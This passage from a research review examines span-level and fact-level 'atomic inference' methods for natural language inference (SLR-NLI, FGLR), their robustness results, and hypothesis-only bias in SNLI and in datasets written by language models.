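Stacey and colleagues used the e-SNLI dataset to check the decisions about spans. Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (*e-SNLI*, 2018) made it by adding explanations to SNLI. Crowdworkers saw both sentences and the correct label, highlighted the words they considered essential to the label, and then wrote a sentence explaining it. Each training pair has one explanation, and each test pair has three. Correct explanations are much harder to produce from artefacts than correct labels. On 100 test pairs, a network given only the hypothesis got 66 labels right, but Camburu and colleagues judged only about 7 of its explanations correct.

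SLR-NLI doesn't write explanations, so the comparison uses the highlights. Whenever the highlighted words in a hypothesis formed a single run, Stacey and colleagues took every span that contained the whole run and checked whether the model gave that span the label of the sentence. They tested three versions:

- The basic model, which never saw a highlight, agreed in 84.75% of cases.
- With span dropout, which hides all the longer spans in 10% of training examples, agreement rose to 87.91%. They added it because the basic model relied too much on longer spans.
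- With the highlights as extra training data, agreement was 88.29%. This version, SLR-NLI-eSNLI, has a further loss that pushes any span containing the whole highlight towards the label of the sentence.

Dropout brought almost all of the improvement that the human highlights did, and accuracy on whole sentences stayed at 90.33%.

However, the test is lenient because it ignores every span that doesn't contain the highlight, so a model that gave all its spans the sentence's label would score 100%. The results show that the model usually reacts to the words people consider important, but not how often it also flags irrelevant words. Wu and colleagues considered the e-SNLI highlights incomplete and had annotators label the phrases, which makes it possible to count false alarms too.

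### Robustness with little training data

Stacey and colleagues expected a model that learns about spans to make better use of a small training set. They trained BERT and SLR-NLI-eSNLI on 1,000 SNLI examples, and again on 100, and tested both on other datasets. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Test set | BERT, 1,000 examples | SLR-NLI-eSNLI, 1,000 | BERT, 100 examples | SLR-NLI-eSNLI, 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
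| SNLI | 73.90 | 74.05 | 51.75 | 60.95 |
| SNLI-hard | 59.25 | 59.51 | 45.34 | 50.46 |
| MNLI matched | 48.46 | 54.76 | 34.80 | 42.50 |
| MNLI mismatched | 49.17 | 57.05 | 34.64 | 43.70 |
| SICK | 52.19 | 52.23 | 37.72 | 45.77 |
| HANS | 50.27 | 50.00 | 50.31 | 49.99 |

The MNLI improvements with 1,000 examples, which the paper's abstract gives as 13% and 16%, are relative gains, equal to 6.3 and 7.9 percentage points. Both are statistically significant, but they are the only clear gains at that size. With 100 examples, SLR-NLI-eSNLI does better on everything except HANS, where both models stay at the 50% baseline. The SICK scores are all below the 57% baseline for the original labels, so the eight-point gain there is little evidence of better inference.

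Product of Experts, reweighting and confidence regularisation all did worse than plain BERT on MNLI when trained on 1,000 examples. Product of Experts scored 42.03% on the matched set. These methods reduce the influence of easy examples, and a training set of 1,000 may be too small for that. However, reweighting had the best score of all on SNLI-hard, 59.83%.

The comparison on SNLI isn't quite fair, because SLR-NLI-eSNLI also trained on human highlights and BERT did not. Stacey and colleagues cite earlier work, some of it Stacey's, in which training on explanations made models more robust. An experiment on SICK, which has no such explanations, partly addresses this. After training on 1,000 SICK examples, plain SLR-NLI beat BERT by 8.7 points on SNLI, 6.2 on SNLI-hard and about 7 on each MNLI set, but scored 2.6 points lower on HANS. Judging by span can therefore help without the highlights,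 though the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed to the gains after training on SNLI.

The gains also probably don't come from less hypothesis-only bias. If they did, the gap between a model's scores on the whole SNLI test set and on SNLI-hard should be smaller for SLR-NLI-eSNLI than for BERT. With 1,000 training examples, the gap is about 14.5 points for both models. With 100, it is 6.4 points for BERT and 10.5 for SLR-NLI-eSNLI, so judging spans helped more on the examples that a hypothesis-only classifier can solve than on the rest. More likely, the span-based model learns the task faster, including the shortcuts. For instance, one entailed hypothesis with four short spans gives it nine spans that should all score low.

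All of these out-of-distribution results come from models trained on at most 1,000 examples. Stacey and colleagues report accuracy only on SNLI for the model trained on the full dataset, so it is unclear whether the advantage lasts when data is plentiful. Stacey later discussed this family of methods under interpretability, and other techniques under robustness, in the abstract for his November 2025 talk, *How to improve the robustness and interpretability of Natural Language Inference models* (Queen Mary University of London, 2025).

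### What the rules guarantee

Stacey, Minervini and colleagues (2023) named the general approach "atomic inference" in *Atomic Inference for NLI with Generated Facts as Atoms*. An atomic inference system makes a hard decision about each part of an input independently and combines the decisions by fixed rules. The paper distinguishes this from the 2022 systems of Wu and colleagues and of Feng and colleagues, in which the prediction for one part can also draw on other parts. If a classifier has access to the whole hypothesis when it labels "a man", the surfboard may determine its answer. That can't happen in SLR-NLI, because BERT has no access to the surfboard when it labels "a man".

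When SLR-NLI labels a hypothesis neutral or contradiction, the flagged spans are guaranteed to be the only parts of the hypothesis that produced the label. For example, one hypothesis for the premise "two women are embracing while holding to go packages" is that the women are sisters who are hugging goodbye after just eating lunch. The model found three separate reasons for answering "neutral", whereas an ordinary classifier would have given only the label.

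The guarantee is weaker in other cases. An entailment label means only that the model flagged no span, so no particular span explains the label. If the only flagged span is the whole hypothesis, the explanation is no more specific than the label. Since BERT receives the entire premise with each span, the method doesn't show which part of the premise mattered.

Judging a hypothesis span by span does not explain why a span got its score. Stacey and colleagues acknowledge that each decision about a span "is no more interpretable than a standard neural network". They think the method may reduce some biases, such as those from the hypothesis's length or its overlap with the premise, but that links between particular words and labels may remain. These links are the core of hypothesis-only bias, and Stacey and colleagues did not test how well the model's spans predict the label without the premise.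 They also expected the method to struggle with hypotheses longer than a sentence and with harder datasets such as Adversarial NLI, on which it later did worse than an ordinary model.

Their examples include mistakes about gender. When a premise mentioned a girl and "another person", the model could label "a man" in the hypothesis as a contradiction, although the other person might well be a man. When a premise mentioned a tattooed basketball player without giving a gender, the model labelled "a man" as entailed. Checking the decisions span by span exposes both errors, which a correct label for the whole sentence could hide. But it doesn't show whether the tattoo, the basketball or something else in the premise led to the second error.

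## How have later researchers tested and used these ideas?

The first follow-up to SLR-NLI came from the same group. At EMNLP in 2024, Stacey, Minervini and colleagues again judged parts separately and combined the judgements by rule, but they split the premise instead of the hypothesis. They worked mainly on Adversarial NLI, a dataset whose hypotheses people wrote to fool existing models. Each hypothesis is a single sentence, but the premises have several, so there is more to split in the premise.

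### Splitting the premise into facts

In their system, Fact-Generated Logical Reasoning (FGLR), the language model GPT-3 lists the facts that a premise states, about 4.7 per example. A much smaller model, DeBERTa, judges each fact against the whole hypothesis, and three rules give the label:

1. If any fact contradicts the hypothesis, the label is contradiction.
2. If none does but at least one fact implies the hypothesis, the label is entailment.
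3. If there is neither, the label is neutral.

One premise describes the Ottawa Sun, a newspaper that Toronto Sun Publishing bought in 1988 and Postmedia bought in 2015. In the hypothesis, Toronto Sun Publishing bought it in the late 1990s. The 1988 purchase date contradicts the hypothesis and the other facts are neutral towards it, so the label is contradiction.

Splitting the premise instead of the hypothesis required a different default label. SLR-NLI predicts entailment when it finds no part of the hypothesis that fails to follow from the premise, since a sentence whose parts all follow normally follows as a whole. When the premise is split into facts and none of them settles the hypothesis either way, the hypothesis is neutral. If entailment were still the default, a hypothesis about something the premise never mentions would be labelled as entailed.

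The second rule requires a single fact to imply the entire hypothesis, so the system can't combine two facts. To reduce this problem, a stronger version of GPT-3 receives the hypothesis at test time and writes one extra fact from the premise that helps check the hypothesis.

The table shows percentage accuracy after training on Adversarial NLI, averaged over ten runs. The last three columns are out-of-distribution tests. ConTRoL has long passages, RTE is an older entailment dataset, and WNLI is built from puzzles about what a pronoun refers to.

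| System | Adversarial NLI | ConTRoL | RTE | WNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DeBERTa-base | 58.5 | 53.7 | 85.0 | 59.6 |
| SLR-NLI | 53.0 | 48.9 | 82.3 | 56.3 |
| Facts, judged by an ordinary NLI model | 54.9 | 46.6 | 77.2 | 74.6 |
| FGLR | 60.7 | 49.1 | 80.8 | 70.7 |

Stacey and colleagues repeated the experiment with BERT and a larger DeBERTa. Across the three networks, SLR-NLI did worse than the plain model in eight of nine out-of-distribution comparisons. The robustness it showed in 2022 after training on small samples of SNLI therefore doesn't carry over to this harder dataset.

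FGLR beats the plain model on Adversarial NLI but does worse on two of the three outside test sets. Its gain on WNLI, the third, probably comes from the facts themselves, because an ordinary model that judges the same kind of facts does even better there. GPT-3.5 wrote the facts for WNLI and may have already worked out what the pronouns refer to.

FGLR's lead on Adversarial NLI depends on the extra fact. Without that fact, it scores 58.4%, about the same as plain DeBERTa, which had no help from a larger model. Stacey and colleagues tried adding the generated facts to plain DeBERTa's input, but training failed and accuracy stayed at chance. They took this as a sign that the comparison is fair, although a failed run can't show whether the facts would have helped. With the larger DeBERTa, the lead disappears (67.7% against 68.1%).

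They also hand-labelled the individual facts for 100 validation examples and compared these labels with the system's, leaving out the extra facts. When FGLR labelled a fact as implying the hypothesis, the human label matched only 24% of the time. Often the fact made the hypothesis likely without implying it. The rules make it certain which facts produced the final label, but the system can still mislabel a fact when the final label is right.

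### Do language models agree with their own judgements of the parts?

SLR-NLI and FGLR both learn to judge parts of an example during training. Srikanth and Rudinger (2025) tested six language models without such training in *NLI under the Microscope*. They used a small Llama model to break 1,000 SNLI hypotheses into simple statements. For example, "Two brothers are climbing a tree to get down their Frisbee" yields "There are two people who are brothers" and six other valid statements. Each tested model labelled the whole example, decided which statements followed from the hypothesis, and then labelled those statements against the premise.

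Deriving the label from the parts, by nearly the same rules as SLR-NLI's, lowered accuracy for every model. The figures are percentages:

| Model | Accuracy on whole examples | Accuracy from the parts | Consistent when right | Consistent when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 89.8 | 81.3 | 86.8 | 59.8 |
| GPT-4o | 88.5 | 81.9 | 89.6 | 74.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 87.7 | 84.8 | 89.5 | 46.3 |
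| Llama 3 8B | 85.2 | 82.9 | 88.2 | 41.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 84.2 | 78.9 | 85.9 | 54.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 82.1 | 74.9 | 80.4 | 46.9 |

The last two columns give the share of examples in which a model's answer for the whole hypothesis is consistent with its answers for the parts. If a model labels the Frisbee hypothesis neutral but judges that the premise entails every statement in it, including that the climbers are brothers, its answers are inconsistent even though "neutral" is correct. Accuracy alone doesn't measure this consistency. GPT-4o-mini is more accurate than GPT-4o but less consistent.

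Consistency can also be measured without knowing the right label, so inconsistent answers can warn of a possible error. GPT-4o-mini's error rate, recalculated from the table, is about 26% when its answers are inconsistent and 7% when they agree. Srikanth and Rudinger treat consistency as necessary but not sufficient evidence of understanding.

The size of the loss depends on how finely the hypothesis is divided. In *Atomic-SNLI*, Huang (2026) applied SLR-NLI's three rules with four ordinary NLI models, and the loss was only 0.6 to 0.8 points. But his decomposition program left 89% of SNLI hypotheses as a single fact, which gave the rules nothing to combine. If his best model's entire loss came from the other 11%, the loss on those hypotheses would be about seven points.

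Huang mainly objects that one wrong judgement can decide the label. Suppose a hypothesis contains two facts, both of which the premise entails. For the first, a model gives entailment a probability of 0.90 and contradiction 0.05. For the second, it gives entailment 0.40 and contradiction 0.45. Under the rules, the second fact makes the whole hypothesis a contradiction. Huang instead adds up the probabilities for each label, which gives entailment 1.30 and contradiction 0.50, so the label is correct. This method tolerates errors better, but it no longer guarantees that particular parts alone produced the label.

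He also trained three models on a version of SNLI divided into facts. Compared with training on ordinary SNLI, this raised accuracy by 7 to 10 points on hypotheses with three facts, though the test set has only 149 of these. The 2024 results also indicate that the rules work better when the model has trained on individual facts. When both models used the same facts, including the extra one, a standard NLI model scored 57.4% on Adversarial NLI, while FGLR, which had trained on facts, scored 60.7%.

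### Does training on SNLI still make models less robust?

Stacey returned to robustness in 2025, without Minervini, in a paper that appeared in the Findings of EACL 2026. Stacey and colleagues studied language models that outsiders can fine-tune only through a company's interface. This rules out both the ensemble and SLR-NLI, which change the training process itself, and leaves only the choice of training data. They fine-tuned each model on 10,000 SNLI examples and compared it with the same model given three worked examples in its prompt:

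| Model | SNLI | Harder outside sets | Easier outside sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, prompted | 85.02% | 64.75% | 83.03% |
| GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned | 92.47% | 59.62% | 79.63% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, prompted | 82.39% | 76.85% | 79.15% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, fine-tuned | 92.61% | 65.90% | 81.38% |

Both models improve on SNLI and get worse on the harder sets. The harder sets are those on which the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini scored below 70%, a definition that slightly favours this result. One round of Adversarial NLI qualifies only because fine-tuning lowered GPT-4o-mini's score on it from 77% to 66%. But the selection didn't use Gemini's scores, which fell even more, so the choice of sets is unlikely to explain the effect. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the hypothesis, so the cause could be any pattern the models learn from SNLI, including hypothesis-only bias.

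Even after this loss, the language models far outperformed smaller encoders of the kind used in the 2020 and 2022 papers. DeBERTa-large trained on all 550,000 SNLI examples scored 93.13% on SNLI but 48.42% on the harder sets, 11 points below the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini. Stacey and colleagues concluded that encoders are no longer suitable baselines for research on robustness. They acknowledge that the language models may have seen some of the test sets before, which would exaggerate the gap. Newer models have long since replaced GPT-4o-mini, from 2024, and Gemini 2.0 Flash, from early 2025, so the exact figures are a poor guide to current systems.

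One of their remedies uses SLR-NLI's rules in reverse. They joined three SNLI hypotheses with the same premise into one long hypothesis and used the rules to derive its label from the three human-assigned labels. Replacing part of the training data with these examples raised GPT-4o-mini's average on the harder sets by 1.15 points, but the gain was not statistically significant with five training runs.

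Nearly all of that gain comes from one of the six sets, COPA-NLI, where accuracy rose from 56.20% to 62.84%. On the other five, the changes range from −0.62 to +0.62 points. Each COPA-NLI hypothesis combines two statements in a claim that one is the more likely cause or effect of the premise, so training on joined sentences may help with this format in particular.

Other choices of data worked better. Adding the examples with the model's least certain predictions raised scores on the harder sets by 1.45 points, and a test with 20 runs confirmed the improvement. Replacing some human-written examples with ones the model generated raised scores on the easier sets by up to 3.66 points.

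### Hypothesis-only bias in text that models write

Language models now write some of the data that crowdworkers once did, and their text also contains artefacts. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral a third of SNLI's training premises and almost the same instructions that SNLI's crowdworkers had received, then trained classifiers on the hypotheses alone.

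A Naive Bayes classifier trained on the human-written hypotheses scored 64% on SNLI and 82% on GPT-4's version, while BERT scored 72% and 88%. The clues that crowdworkers leave therefore predict the labels even better in GPT-4's hypotheses. BERT scored between 86% and 96% when it was trained and tested on hypotheses written by the same language model.

The models reuse the same words much more than people do. GPT-4 used "swimming" about 16,000 times in its 134,000 training hypotheses, and 92% of those uses were in contradictions. In an SNLI sample of the same size, the most frequent word that strongly signals contradiction is "sleeping", which occurs about 1,700 times. A Naive Bayes classifier that used only ten words got more than 60% right on each model's data but barely did better than guessing on SNLI.

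Some clues come straight from the prompt, as some of the crowdworkers' clues may have. The words "someone" and "catch" appear in the prompt's example of a neutral sentence, and both became signs of neutral in Llama's data. The labels were good, so checking them would not have revealed the problem. In a sample, Proebsting and Poliak agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels, compared with 92.7% of SNLI's.

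In the 2024 paper on facts, Stacey and colleagues withheld from training the facts written with knowledge of the hypothesis, partly so that DeBERTa couldn't learn artefacts in them that give away the label.

Dataset builders have also started to design datasets to avoid artefacts. For *SEA-NLI*, Chomphooyod, Ngui and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.2 to write pairs about Southeast Asian cultures. Their prompts banned simple negation in contradictions and words such as "might" in neutral sentences, and limited differences in length. They discarded or rewrote any pair that a word-count classifier or DeBERTa could label correctly, and native speakers checked the rest.

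Their hypothesis-only check gave F1 scores (a measure that combines precision and recall) of 21% to 29%, which they compare with 33% for random guessing. These scores are weaker evidence against hypothesis-only bias than they appear, because they came from prompting two existing language models, not from training a classifier on the dataset that could learn patterns specific to it. A model that always answers "neutral" when it has no premise would also score only about 17% if the labels are balanced, even though a third of its answers would be right. The dataset also has other shortcuts, such as ranking hypotheses by how many words they share with the premise, which gives an F1 of 54% on the standard part of the dataset.

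### What has become of the ensemble?

Later researchers have mostly cited the 2020 ensemble as a baseline or an example of adversarial debiasing, and have not built on it. In 2025, Stacey and colleagues themselves listed it among earlier methods that trained on SNLI and tested on MNLI. The ensemble raised the score on MNLI's matched set by 0.80 points, to 54.18%, and lowered the score on the mismatched set by 0.10 points. Their fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini scores about 87% on both sets before any remedy is applied.

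Recent attempts to remove the bias tend to change the training data or the weight of each example. Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, looked for word pairs such as "nobody is" that predict a label in SNLI, then used a language model to change the premise slightly so that the same hypothesis needed a different label. For the hypothesis "The boys are outside", the model changed a premise about two boys on a trampoline to put them indoors. The hypothesis now occurs with two labels, so its wording alone is no longer enough to predict the right one.

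He fine-tuned a small model, ELECTRA, on these pairs mixed with ordinary SNLI examples. The share of pairs in which it labelled both versions correctly rose from 63.5% to 81.0%, while accuracy on SNLI fell by one point to 88.4%. The result shows that the model overcame these particular clues, but it is weaker evidence of robustness elsewhere, because the test pairs came from the same process as the training pairs.

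*Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* weights examples and reports that the main model's agreement with a hypothesis-only model fell from 49.85% to 45.00%, with almost no loss of accuracy. It gives the hypothesis-only model's accuracy as both 57.7% and 45.8%. The higher figure can't belong to this comparison, because models with accuracies of 57.7% and 89.1% must agree on at least 46.8% of the examples, which is more than the reported 45.00%.

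Researchers still use SNLI-hard, on which both the ensemble and SLR-NLI were tested. In *Don't Learn, Ground*, Ignatev, Santeer and colleagues (2025) sampled about 280 examples each from the hard and easy parts of SNLI. RoBERTa, an encoder fine-tuned for NLI, did considerably worse on the hard examples, and so did GPT-4o when it judged each hypothesis against a generated picture of the premise. A crude measure of word overlap between premise and hypothesis did better on the hard examples than on the easy ones. If that holds beyond this small sample, SNLI-hard has weaker clues in the hypothesis but still lets models use shared words as a shortcut. An adversary that receives only the hypothesis can't detect such a shortcut.
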